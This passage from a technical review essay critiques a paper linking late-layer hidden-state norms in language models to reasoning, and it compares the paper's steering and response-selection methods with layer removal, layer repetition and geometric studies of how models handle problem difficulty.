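h′ = h + λ · h*

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that this increases the norm, because the two vectors point in similar directions. But the next block uses only the direction of the sum, so its input changes less the more closely the two vectors align. If h has length 100, h* has length 120, the cosine between them is 0.9 and λ is 0.1, the norm rises by 11 per cent while the direction turns by less than 3 degrees.

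The main text and the appendix also conflict on where the method intervenes. In the main text, the method adds the stored state when it detects a norm peak. In the appendix's pseudocode, it adds the stored state with a certain probability after several consecutive low-norm tokens, then pauses before it can act again. Elsewhere in the appendix, Zhang and colleagues also associate steering with runs of low norms. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the gains came from changing tokens that were not peaks, so they would not be evidence that norm peaks are where extra reasoning helps.

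A comparison with other steering methods bears more directly on what the norm adds. On AIME 2024, the results were:

| Steering method | Qwen3-4B | R1-distilled Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| Norm-based | 66.7 | 51.7 |
| Entropy-based | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| Based on token log-probability | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| SAE-based | 65.0 | 53.3 |

The norm-based version also beat the entropy-based one on MMLU-Pro by about 2 to 3 points in both models. This is some evidence that the norm is not just a stand-in for output uncertainty. The evidence would be stronger if Zhang and colleagues had explained how the rival methods work. If the entropy-based method adds the same vectors at the same rate and differs only in its trigger, the comparison isolates the choice of tokens, but if it also adds other vectors, those could explain the gap.

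Norm-based and SAE-based steering performed about equally well. On the two AIME sets, neither led by more than 2.5 points in either model. The norm is therefore the more practical choice, since it requires no SAE. The similar scores don't show that the two methods act on the same internal process.

### Choosing the response with the highest score

The third method doesn't change the model's computation. It generates several responses to a question, scores each by its norms and keeps the one with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues define this score in three different ways:

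- In the main text, it is the sum of all hidden-state norms over every token of the response and every layer from one third of the depth upwards.
- In the appendix on response selection, it is the sum of the heights of norm peaks in the last third of the tokens and the last quarter of the layers.
- In the sensitivity analysis, the default score is the number of peaks divided by the number of tokens.

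These scores can rank responses differently. A response of 8,000 tokens with an average norm of 200 has a sum of 1.6 million per layer, while one of 4,000 tokens with an average norm of 300 has a sum of 1.2 million. The longer response ranks higher by sum even though its average norm is lower. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this advantage.

With Qwen3-4B, the sum and the default score both gave 66.7 per cent on AIME 2024, and a plain count of peaks gave 70.0 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the exact formula matters little. Using only middle layers gave 61.7 per cent, which they interpret as support for late-layer reasoning. But norms in late layers also reflect how confident the model is in its next word, and confidence is often used to choose among responses.

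Their comparison may overstate the benefit of selection. The table compares the chosen response with the average accuracy of eight responses, although the text describes the baseline as the response with the highest average log-probability. Average accuracy is a weak baseline. If a model solves a problem in five of eight attempts, its average accuracy is 62.5 per cent, but a majority vote would choose the correct answer.

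*Tracing the Traces* (Vilas and colleagues, 2026) compares a different selection method based on hidden states with majority voting. That method cut token use by up to 70 per cent while maintaining or improving accuracy on average. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with a plain majority vote or with choosing the longest response. They include DeepConf, which uses the model's confidence to filter or weight the votes. On Qwen3-4B, weighted DeepConf did better than their method on BBH (89.8 against 87.2 per cent), but worse on AIME 2024 (63.3 against 66.7) and much worse on MMLU-Pro (61.1 against 71.4). DeepConf's MMLU-Pro score is almost 7 points below that of an average single response, which is odd for a voting method and suggests a problem with the baseline.

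Some figures for the norm-based method are also uncertain because the tables disagree. With selection, Qwen3-4B scored 50.2 per cent on GPQA. Its score without selection is 48.9 per cent in one table and 50.2 in another, so the gain is either 1.3 points or zero. For the R1-distilled Llama-8B on MMLU-Pro, one table shows selection raising the score from 39.8 to 42.3 per cent, and another shows a rise from 59.3 to 60.3.

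Combining steering with selection did worse than steering alone in both models. The R1-distilled Llama-8B solved 33.3 per cent of AIME 2025 without help, 40.0 per cent with steering, and only 23.3 per cent when the method chose among steered responses. If a higher norm meant more reasoning, selection should still have worked on responses whose norms steering had raised. Zhang and colleagues think steering alters the distribution of norms on which selection relies. That is plausible, but it means an intervention can change the norm without a corresponding change in the quality of the reasoning. Combining steering with repeated layers worked better, raising the Llama model's score to 43.3 per cent.

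### Losses on factual questions

All three methods lowered accuracy on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that the model has to answer from memory. Repeating layers lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 3.6 points, or about one in eight of its correct answers, and the R1-distilled Llama-8B's score by 1.5 points. Both models also did worse on PubMedQA, but repeating layers and steering slightly improved their ability to follow detailed instructions.

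Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to overthinking, in which the model tries to derive facts that it should recall. This may be right, but they don't check whether the responses contain more deliberation. Without that check, their explanation fits any result, because a gain can be attributed to useful reasoning and a loss to too much of it. Repeating a layer could also harm factual recall more directly, by disturbing the state from which the model reads out a name or a date.

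The result for response selection is more informative, because selection doesn't alter the responses. On NQ-Open, the response chosen for its high score was right 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 28.8 per cent for an average response. The score therefore doesn't measure answer quality in general, and someone using it would need to know beforehand whether a question calls for reasoning.

### Why accuracy could rise without better reasoning

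Zhang and colleagues stopped every response at 16,384 tokens. On AIME, a model may reach this limit before it gives an answer, so an intervention that shortened some responses could raise accuracy without improving the reasoning. Sukthanker and Cameron found that repeating layers in a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters raised average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 from 44 to 48 per cent, but making the original model end its reasoning shortly before the limit raised it to 54 per cent. Repeating layers still had some benefit when both versions had this rule, but a comparison without it would have been misleading. *The Tell-Tale Norm* doesn't report how many responses reached the limit.

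Results for another model family suggest that something of this kind happened. Steering raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning on GSM8K from 79.6 to 88.3 per cent. The ordinary Phi-4, which lacks the extra reasoning training, scored 95.0 per cent without steering. The reasoning version probably scored lower because it often failed to finish or to state its answer in the required form, not because it is so much worse at school arithmetic. Steering probably reduced these failures.

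Changing a late state can also affect how the model samples its words. Repeating a layer may make the output probabilities more or less concentrated at the tokens where the choice is uncertain. Sukthanker and Cameron found that many loops improved a model's raw predictions only by making an overconfident model less confident, so they corrected for confidence before comparing loops. Zhang and colleagues could have checked for this effect by adjusting the sampling temperature (which controls how often a model picks less likely words) only at norm peaks.

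### What gains can prove about location

To show that norm peaks are the right places for extra computation, researchers would have to test the same amount of computation elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues used random tokens as a control for suppression, but not for repeated layers or steering. They also didn't repeat middle layers for comparison. Sukthanker and Cameron cite a study of nine model architectures in which the best layers to repeat were between 45 and 60 per cent of the way through the model, well before the last quarter.

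Venhoff and colleagues ran the missing kind of control, steering at random tokens, in the conference version of their work on steering base models. Their main method added vectors for categories of reasoning at tokens where the base model and its reasoning-trained counterpart disagreed about the next word. In two models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, this closed about 77 per cent of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning model. With steering at random tokens, the smaller model did worse than with no steering (−8 per cent), while the larger one closed 28 per cent of the gap.

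Placement clearly mattered in both models, but in the larger one, random placement achieved more than a third of the full effect. A gain alone therefore doesn't show that the chosen tokens were special. For example, if repeating layers at random tokens raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 60 to 64 per cent, choosing the peaks would account for 6 of the 10 points gained by repeating layers there.

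Even a successful control would only identify good places to intervene, which need not be where the model reasons. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors for single layers of base models by rewarding better reasoning. Together, the vectors reproduced a large part of the improvement from full reasoning training. The last-layer vector worked mainly by making certain first words of the response, such as "To" and "Step", more likely. The second-to-last-layer vector made process words and structural symbols more likely and left attention patterns largely unchanged.

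Zhang and colleagues intervene on late-layer hidden states at a few tokens, many of them connectives. These interventions could likewise work by changing the next word, and the reasoning that follows may take place in any layer. Researchers could test this by repeating the layer while forcing the model to write the word it would have chosen without the repetition, then checking whether any gain remains.

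## Whether reasoning takes place in middle or late layers

Zhang and colleagues place reasoning in roughly the last quarter of a model's layers, where their reasoning features and the hidden-state norm both rise. Other researchers have compared layers without treating either signal as a sign of reasoning, by measuring what each layer adds, removing or repeating layers, or tracking when the next-token prediction settles. Most of their results suggest that middle layers do much of the calculation and that late layers mainly turn the result into a word. However, some models depend on a late layer for mathematics.

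### What each layer adds

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They measured each layer's contribution by dividing the length of the vector it adds by the length of the hidden state it receives:

relative contribution = ‖attention output + MLP output‖ / ‖h‖

A layer that adds a vector of length 20 to a state of length 100 has a relative contribution of 0.2, but the same vector added to a state of length 400 has a relative contribution of only 0.05. On ten problems from GSM8K, relative contributions were fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and grew again only in the last few layers. The drop is partly due to growth in the state's norm, the denominator of the ratio, but it also means that these layers tend to change the state's direction less.

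Most of the 20 layers in the last quarter of this model contribute little by this measure. The exception at the very end resembles the pattern in the R1-distilled Llama models, whose reasoning features also become clearly more active only in the last few layers. Those features may therefore help with the final steps of preparing the next word.

Csordás and colleagues also compared the direction of each added vector with that of the existing state. After the earliest layers, most layers in the first half of the model tended to add vectors that pointed against the state, which suggests that they erase or replace information. Near the middle this reversed, and later layers mostly strengthened what was already there.

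Researchers tested which layers build on each other by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on the layers after it, but it affected the final prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Late layers therefore seem to adjust the prediction separately rather than carry out a long calculation in sequence.

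In another test, the researchers skipped a layer only for the tokens up to a certain point and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on these later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. But both runs used the same fixed text, so skipping a layer could not change any word. When a model writes its own text, a late layer can change a word from "so" to "but" and alter everything that follows. The experiment therefore shows only that late layers pass little to later tokens through the hidden states.

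If harder problems require longer calculations inside a model, the model might use its late layers more when solving them. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. If layer 10 has an effect of 3 and layer 30 an effect of 1, the score is (10 × 3 + 30 × 1) / 4 = 15. The score did not increase with difficulty on MATH, a set of competition problems, or with the number of linked facts a question required. The samples were small, with 20 examples per level. Small models that the researchers trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more depth for later steps, so the transformer design doesn't rule out greater use of late layers.

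### Removing a single layer

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set all the attention and MLP weights of each layer to zero in turn, so that the layer added nothing to the residual stream. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the base model and three further-trained versions of each. Removing the most important layers cut accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 by 60 to 80 per cent. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were 10 to 30 per cent.

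The critical layers were 15 and 18 out of 32 in Llama, near the middle, and layer 23 out of 28 in Qwen, in the last quarter. The Qwen result is some of the best evidence that late layers play a role in reasoning, because the model still wrote largely fluent text without layer 23.

In the removal experiments, Llama depended on earlier layers than Qwen did. This is hard to reconcile with the view in *The Tell-Tale Norm* that structure for reasoning forms in earlier layers in Qwen models than in Llama models. Distillation from R1 did not change which layers were critical. The two studies used Qwen models from different generations, but both included R1-distilled Llama-8B.

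Removing a layer may also appear to harm mathematics more than factual recall because mathematical answers are longer. Suppose removing a layer gives every token a 0.5 per cent chance of a fatal error. A five-token answer would then have a 97.5 per cent chance of avoiding such an error, but a 200-token solution would have only a 37 per cent chance, even though the layer matters equally for both.

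*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) avoided this problem by asking directly for the answer to a calculation and measuring the probability of the correct token. Removing layers near the middle still lowered accuracy substantially, so the damage was not limited to writing out a long solution. The study also found that removing a single layer could severely damage performance on GSM8K and a programming test, while the quality of news summaries mostly survived, except when removing the layer made the text degenerate in general.

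The sharp critical layers do not appear in every test. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B, the model in which Nepal and colleagues found two critical layers, and measured its accuracy on MathQA, a multiple-choice test. Removing an early layer lowered accuracy by at most 6 points, and smaller losses extended into the middle layers. Choosing among given answers may require less calculation than writing a solution, or give errors fewer chances to accumulate.

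Other methods also suggest that reasoning takes place in the middle layers. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) looked for signs that a model was combining rules, in five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. These signs were concentrated in the middle layers. Probes were also best at recognising the same rule across different vocabularies there, so stock phrases are a less likely explanation for these results than for many SAE features. Disturbing components in the middle layers changed later processing more than disturbing the outer layers did.

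*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes a detector trained to recognise faulty reasoning from hidden states. A version that used only how the states moved scored 63.1 on average. Adding their positions in the first third of the layers raised the score to 63.7, while adding those in the middle third raised it to 75.6. Using positions from all 32 layers gave 74.0. On factual tests, however, using all the layers gave a higher score than using the middle third (63.7 against 61.3). The late layers therefore contained useful information, but it helped more in detecting factual errors than reasoning errors.

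### Repeating middle layers

If some layers carry out steps of reasoning, running them again might allow more steps. Koishekenov, Lipani and Cancedda (2025) tested this in *Encode, Think, Decode* with OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 16 layers. They ran the first seven and last five layers once and repeated the four in between. To choose this block, they measured how much each layer changed the hidden state's direction and looked for the depths at which the pattern changed. They then reran the final phase of pretraining with this repetition, using the original data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

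| Passes through the block | GSM8K | MATH | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original model) | 44.1 | 4.6 | 37.6 |
| 2 | 51.1 | 5.5 | 38.1 |
| 3 | 54.4 | 6.2 | 37.6 |
| 4 | 55.5 | 3.7 | 37.7 |
| 5 | 56.6 | 4.3 | 38.2 |

Extra passes helped with school arithmetic but hardly changed factual recall. On MATH the gain disappeared after three passes, though the model solved so few of these problems that the changes were small in absolute terms.

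Koishekenov and colleagues also varied the starting point of the four-layer block from layer 2 to layer 12. Repeating layers 8 to 11 was best for mathematics, and repeating layers 4 to 7 was best for reading comprehension. This comparison is more direct evidence about location than a gain from repeating one block, because the amount of computation stayed the same. The exact boundaries mattered less. Repeating the 12 middle layers once gave a score of 29.3 per cent on the mathematics tests, against 29.6 per cent for the four-layer block with the same total computation.

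A late block could do badly when repeated for a reason unrelated to reasoning. Repetition feeds a block's output back in as its input, and late layers produce states that are ready to be converted into a word, which may differ from the states those layers normally receive. Retraining can also change what a block does. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that repeated blocks tend to reproduce the stages of an ordinary model within each pass. A block that learns its own early, middle and late stages no longer shows what its layers did before retraining.

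Repeating layers without retraining avoids the second problem. The blog post *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026) describes a version of Qwen2-72B with seven middle layers repeated, which reached first place on a public ranking of open models. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* found that the best blocks to repeat were at about 40 to 60 per cent of the depth in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. The gains were small. On GSM8K, the smaller Gemma model improved from 25.0 to at most 26.4 per cent, which is close to the margin of error. Replacing the repeated computation with random noise of the same size gave 24.8 per cent.

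*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, one of the main models in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, on part of MMLU-Pro with each possible block of consecutive layers repeated or skipped. The best block to repeat was layers 18 to 22 out of 36. Skipping blocks of layers after layer 25 did little harm, although the rise in reasoning features starts at about layer 27.

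Suppressing high-norm states in the last quarter of the layers damaged this model far more than skipping late layers did, but suppression also shrinks what earlier layers have contributed. If the late layers did most of the reasoning, skipping them should have done more damage than suppression. However, the remaining late layers may compensate for the skipped ones, so this result doesn't prove that the skipped layers are unnecessary.

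Training can also make late layers more useful. *From Growing to Looping* compared an ordinary model of 1.7 billion parameters with a "depth-grown" one, which was gradually deepened during training by duplicating middle layers. The two models predicted text equally well, but the depth-grown model scored 48.0 per cent on simple reasoning tasks, against 34.6 per cent for the ordinary one. A typical task gives "a=3, b=8, c=a, d=b" and asks for c. On one task of this kind, predictions read out from intermediate layers kept improving until a later layer in the depth-grown model than in the ordinary one.

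So more use of late layers can accompany better reasoning. But the hidden-state norm grew more slowly with depth in the depth-grown model than in the ordinary one, so a rise in late-layer norms cannot be taken as a rise in reliance on late layers, or the reverse.

### When the prediction settles

Another method asks at which layer the model has more or less decided on the next token. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, applied the unembedding matrix to the hidden state at every layer and compared the resulting prediction with the final one. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with nothing in common:

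JSD(p, q) = H((p + q) / 2) − ½ H(p) − ½ H(q)

Here p and q are the two sets of probabilities and H is entropy in bits. A token settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. The researchers call it a deep-thinking token if it settles in the last 15 per cent of the layers, which is layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model.

Suppose the final prediction gives "so" a probability of 0.1 and "but" a probability of 0.9. If an earlier layer gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.53 and the token has not settled. If it gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.40 and the token counts as settled, even though that layer still favors "so". A token also still counts as settled if its prediction later moves away from the final one. Settling depth is therefore only a rough guide to when the model has chosen a word.

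In an answer by GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, the predictions for words such as "and" and "is" often settled in early layers, while those for tokens after "+" or "=" and for the symbols of the final answer settled in late layers. After its first appearance, the answer "13" settled progressively earlier, perhaps because the model could then copy it from the text. This suggests that newly calculated results appear in the prediction only in late layers, but it does not show at which layer the model calculated them.

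The share of deep-thinking tokens correlated with accuracy, with an average coefficient of 0.69 across 32 combinations of models and benchmarks. Each coefficient comes from only five points, because the researchers sorted the responses into five groups and averaged the accuracy in each. Using brevity as the predictor instead gave an average coefficient of 0.59. At a higher reasoning level, GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate, but its share of deep-thinking tokens fell. Chen, Peng and colleagues suggest that the model then spreads its work over more tokens, with less revision in the late layers for each one.

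This measure may also depend on the norm more than it seems to. The published formula omits the final normalisation, as does the formula for layer output entropy in *The Tell-Tale Norm*. If the code also omits it, a prediction could settle late simply because the norm grows late.

### Late activations that elicit long chains of thought

Outside *The Tell-Tale Norm*, the most direct support for late layers comes from Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*. They fed 7-billion-parameter Qwen models long, correct responses that contained self-reflection and short, incorrect ones that did not, then compared the activations of individual MLP neurons. Almost no neurons before layer 18 had activations that differed by more than 4 between the two kinds of response. The number of such neurons rose steadily after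 that, and more than half of them were in the last layer.

The fixed cut-off of 4 favours late layers if neuron values grow with depth, as MLP outputs do in some models. The contrast also reflects differences in length, vocabulary and correctness as well as reasoning. Amplifying the neurons is therefore more informative than examining their distribution. Zhao and colleagues amplified them during generation and also inserted "wait" after sentences with many digits. In their full method, the amplification is strongest just after "wait" and then fades, as the neurons' natural activity does. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 in per cent.

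| Intervention | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2 | 68.0 |
| "Wait" inserted | 66.0 | 64.0 |
| Constant amplification | 69.2 | 64.2 |
| "Wait" and constant amplification | 66.4 | 62.6 |
| "Wait" and fading amplification | 72.0 | 76.0 |

Inserting "wait" made both models reflect more often but lowered their accuracy. Adding the fading amplification raised accuracy by 6 points in one model and 12 in the other, compared with "wait" alone. The neurons can therefore influence how well a model uses a pause for reflection. The table does not include a test that amplifies other neurons equally strongly, so the gain may not be specific to these neurons.

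Even a specific effect would not show that the reasoning happens in the last layer, because neurons there can act only by changing the next word. Any checking the model does after that word may use all its layers.

### Where a result is computed and where it is visible

These findings conflict less if calculating a result, holding it and expressing it take place in different layers. Consider an invented model with 30 layers that answers (3 + 4) × 6 without writing any working:

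| Layers | What happens | What the methods would find |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | The model adds 3 and 4 and stores 7 | Removing a layer here ruins the answer |
| 14–16 | It multiplies 7 by 6 and stores 42 | Removing a layer here also ruins the answer, and repeating the block may allow another step |
| 17–25 | The residual stream carries 42 forward | Layers contribute little, and skipping one does little harm |
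| 26–30 | The model makes "42" the most likely next token | The prediction settles, and features linked to the answer are strongest |

The strongest signal can appear many layers after the model has finished a calculation. Suppose layer 16 completes a calculation and writes the result with a strength of 10 along one direction, and each layer from 26 to 30 adds another 8. The strength is then 18 at layer 26 and 50 at layer 30. If the SAE at each layer has an encoder offset of −15 for the feature that reads this direction, the feature's activation is 0 from layer 16 to layer 25, 3 at layer 26 and 35 at layer 30. The feature seems to appear ten layers after the model computed the result, and a researcher who looked for the strongest signal would choose layer 30.

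Something similar may happen in real models, since Csordás and colleagues found that late layers tend to strengthen existing directions. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) also found that a linear formula could predict a large part of the variation in the hidden states of Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B from the states several layers earlier. The predictable share was smaller when the layers were further apart, and massive activations may inflate it.

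Poduval and colleagues trained SAEs only on the part of each hidden state that the formula could not predict. They did this to make interventions at several layers more reliable, but researchers could also test the late-layer claim by selecting reasoning features from these remainders instead of from whole hidden states. If the features still surged in the last quarter of layers, the late layers would be adding something new. Otherwise, the usual SAEs had probably been detecting amplified information from earlier layers.

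Removing layers can also mislead because a layer may be necessary without doing the calculation. In the invented model, removing layer 28 might stop "42" from becoming the most likely token, even though the result was already there. Nepal and colleagues found that Qwen could not write coherent text without layer 1, but this does not show that layer 1 specialises in mathematics. Removing a layer may also hurt performance because later layers then receive states unlike those in training. The evidence that the critical middle layers play a role in calculation is stronger, since removing them damages arithmetic much more than recall. But they could still serve something that arithmetic needs more than recall does, such as keeping track of exact numbers.

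Real models may not divide a problem into steps as neatly as the invented one. In Llama 3.1 8B, Csordás and colleagues replaced the hidden state of one token at a time with an uninformative average and checked how much the answer changed. In an arithmetic problem, replacing the numbers for any step stopped affecting the answer at about the same depth, around the middle of the model. If the model had worked through the steps in order, the numbers for later steps should have affected the answer until deeper layers. The test shows when the model has finished reading the numbers from their original positions, but the model could still be calculating with them at the position of the answer.

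With a chain of thought, each step passes through the whole model. The model can calculate 7 in its middle layers, write "7" with the help of its late layers, and read that token back at the first layer to begin the multiplication. If the late layers wrote "8" by mistake, the next step would probably start from 8, and the answer would be 48. Late layers therefore affect written reasoning even if they calculate nothing themselves, because they determine which results later steps can use.

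## Can internal geometry measure how hard a model is reasoning?

A signal could indicate how much a model reasons even if it doesn't show where. To support this use of the norm, Zhang and colleagues added up the late-layer norms over each response by Qwen3-8B and found much higher totals on AIME and GPQA than on MMLU-Pro, which they describe as simpler and more general. Other researchers have studied the path that hidden states trace from token to token and linked its shape to the difficulty of a problem or the correctness of an answer.

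Response length and problem difficulty complicate both approaches. Harder problems usually get longer responses, and length alone changes many statistics. A signal that reflects only a problem's difficulty can predict failure without containing any information about a particular attempt.

### How totals grow with length

A total over tokens increases with every token, whatever the model is doing. Suppose that every hidden state in the last nine layers of a model has norm 200:

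| | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Norm of each hidden state | 200 | 200 |
| Total over nine layers | 1.8 million | 21.6 million |

The long response has 12 times the total because it has 12 times as many tokens. Real norms vary little within a layer, apart from a few outliers, so the total over a long response is close to the token count multiplied by a constant.

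The total may still be a fair measure of computation, since the model makes one pass through its layers for each token, but the token count measures this equally well and doesn't require access to hidden states. To show that the norm adds information, researchers would have to compare average norms at the same layer, preferably in responses of equal length.

Zhang and colleagues also cite the benchmark totals as a reason to set a separate threshold for norm peaks in each response, but the threshold applies to the norms of single tokens. In the example, one threshold would suit both responses, although their totals differ 12-fold. They acknowledge that norm statistics vary with subject area as well as difficulty, and that the norm is not a complete or one-dimensional measure of reasoning.

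### Difficulty, effort, uncertainty and correctness

The question of how hard a model is reasoning can refer to at least four quantities:

| Quantity | What it describes | Common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | A problem, for a given model or group of models | Share of attempts that fail |
| Effort | A response | Amount of computation, such as the number of tokens |
| Uncertainty | A position in the text | Entropy of the next-token probabilities |
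| Correctness | A response | Whether the final answer is right |

A problem's difficulty, the number of reasoning steps it takes, the length of the answer and the model's uncertainty often change together, but they don't have to. Multiplying two long numbers takes many steps, but few of them are uncertain. A question about an obscure date can be very difficult, yet the model may answer it wrongly in five tokens. Hidden-state norms correlate with output entropy, so a higher norm on hard problems could reflect uncertainty instead of more reasoning.

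Difficulty can also mean different things for different models, as Bulut (2026) found in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*. Two small open models attempted competition mathematics problems from scratch, with limits of between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens. Excluding the problems that each model solved almost at once, Ministral-3 3B solved none at the lowest limit and 79 per cent at the highest, while Gemma-4 E4B solved 10 to 12 per cent at every limit. A signal that rises on hard problems might therefore accompany productive work in Ministral and futile work in Gemma.

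### Taking length out of the path

At a given layer, the hidden states of successive tokens form a path. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, measured how direct this path is:

directness = (distance from the first state to the last) / (total distance travelled)

Longer paths tend to be less direct. Suppose neighbouring states are 100 apart, as are the first and last states. With 10 steps, directness is 100/1,000 = 0.1. With 100 steps it is 0.01, although the model may have been doing the same thing throughout.

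To remove this effect, the researchers fitted a line that predicts directness from the logarithm of response length, then used only the difference between the measured and predicted values. For example, the line might predict 0.020 for a response of 5,000 tokens and 0.012 for one of 10,000. An easy problem with a 5,000-token response and a directness of 0.018 would be 0.002 below the prediction, while a hard problem with a 10,000-token response and a directness of 0.014 would be 0.002 above it. The hard problem's path would therefore be less direct than the easy problem's before the correction but more direct after it.

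The study covered 500 programming problems, 500 mathematics problems and 500 logic puzzles, in which the task is to decide whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. The researchers estimated each problem's difficulty from the success rates of 32 models. They compared six reasoning models, including QwQ-32B and several R1-distilled models, with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. They recorded every tenth token at five layers, over five attempts per problem. The table gives the median rank correlation between difficulty and corrected directness.

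| Problems | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logic puzzles | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Before the correction for length, the figure for reasoning models on programming was −0.73, which would have led to the opposite conclusion. The corrected result suggests that reasoning models respond differently to hard programming problems, beyond writing more. But the effect nearly disappears in mathematics, and ordinary models also show it on logic puzzles. The programming pattern appeared at all five layers, so it isn't specific to the late ones.

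The result depends partly on how response length is corrected for. Gjølbye and colleagues tried three alternatives to the original method, one of which agreed closely with it. Another used the logarithm of directness as well as of length, and the models' correlations then bore almost no relation to the original ones (a rank agreement of −0.003). The third compared responses within groups of similar length and gave an agreement of −0.62, so models with high correlations under the original method tended to have low ones under this method. They report that the gap between reasoning and ordinary models on programming appeared under all four methods, though its size varied. The correlation between difficulty and a second statistic, the variability of the path's bending, ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 depending on the method.

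The shape of the path may also reflect what the model writes. Three language models labelled each sentence of the programming responses. In the R1-distilled models, the link between difficulty and directness was associated with more changes of strategy and expressions of uncertainty. Gjølbye and colleagues do not claim that this association is causal, because the labels and the paths come from the same text.

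Length causes similar trouble when an AI agent works over many turns of conversation. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometry of Divergence* that failed episodes ran longer because of retries and stalls. They note that a longer path bends more whether or not the agent succeeds, so they used one hidden state per turn and compared episodes by turn number.

### How many dimensions a response uses

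Another approach is to count the directions in which hidden states vary during a response. Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, 2026) define effective dimension as the number of perpendicular directions needed to capture a set share of this variation, such as 95 per cent. They tested three Qwen2.5 models on 43 of the easiest and 43 of the hardest problems in MATH-500, with three responses to each.

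They used the AUROC to measure how well effective dimension separates the two groups. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hard problem has a higher effective dimension than a randomly chosen easy one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Model | Dimensions, easy problems | Dimensions, hard problems | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 133 | 186 | 0.90 |
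| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 127 | 206 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 155 | 285 | 0.96 |

However, the states of n tokens can vary in at most n − 1 directions, so longer responses can have a higher effective dimension. If 101 states vary equally in all 100 available directions, the effective dimension is 95. For 301 states and 300 directions, it is 285. Real hidden states are less evenly spread, but the example shows that length alone could produce a gap as large as the one in the table.

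Masoomi and colleagues repeated the comparison without the responses that had reached the 1,200-token limit, and a large gap remained. This rules out cut-off responses as the cause, but the remaining responses could still differ in length. Their test on the first 20 per cent of each response doesn't control for length either, because a fifth of a long response contains more tokens than a fifth of a short one.

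Gjølbye and colleagues corrected a nearly identical measure, which used 90 per cent of the variation, for length. In reasoning models, the correction reduced the measure's correlation with difficulty from +0.65 to +0.18 on programming and from +0.58 to zero on logic puzzles. The mathematics results were mixed. Length therefore probably explains much of the separation that Masoomi and colleagues found, though nobody has applied the correction to their data.

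Their tests at other depths are also relevant to the claim about late layers. The AUROC was almost the same at about 50, 75 and 89 per cent of the depth, and in the largest model it was 0.96 at all three. Whatever this measure captures about difficulty is already present halfway through the model.

### Predicting whether an answer will be right

Masoomi and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether a response was correct from seven properties of the path, such as its average position, end points and speed. On questions it had not seen, the classifier achieved an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.88 using only the first fifth of a response. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

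Difficulty could account for much of this. The published accuracies are enough to calculate the AUROC of a predictor that uses only whether a problem came from the easy or the hard group. For the largest model, 124 of the 186 correct responses were to easy problems, and 67 of the 72 incorrect ones were to hard problems. The predictor's AUROC is the average of these two shares, 0.80.

| Model | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard | AUROC, difficulty group only | AUROC, path |
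|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 63.6% | 11.6% | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 85.3% | 17.1% | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.1% | 48.1% | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The path did better in two models and worse in the third. Even where it did better, it may have reflected the differences in difficulty that remain between problems in the same group. The data are hardly enough to settle this, because for most problems the three responses were all right or all wrong, and few problems had both.

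Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, use a measure closer to the norm. For each token they calculate how far the hidden state has moved since the previous token, and they average this distance over layers and tokens:

StALT = average over tokens of Σ w · ‖h(this token) − h(previous token)‖

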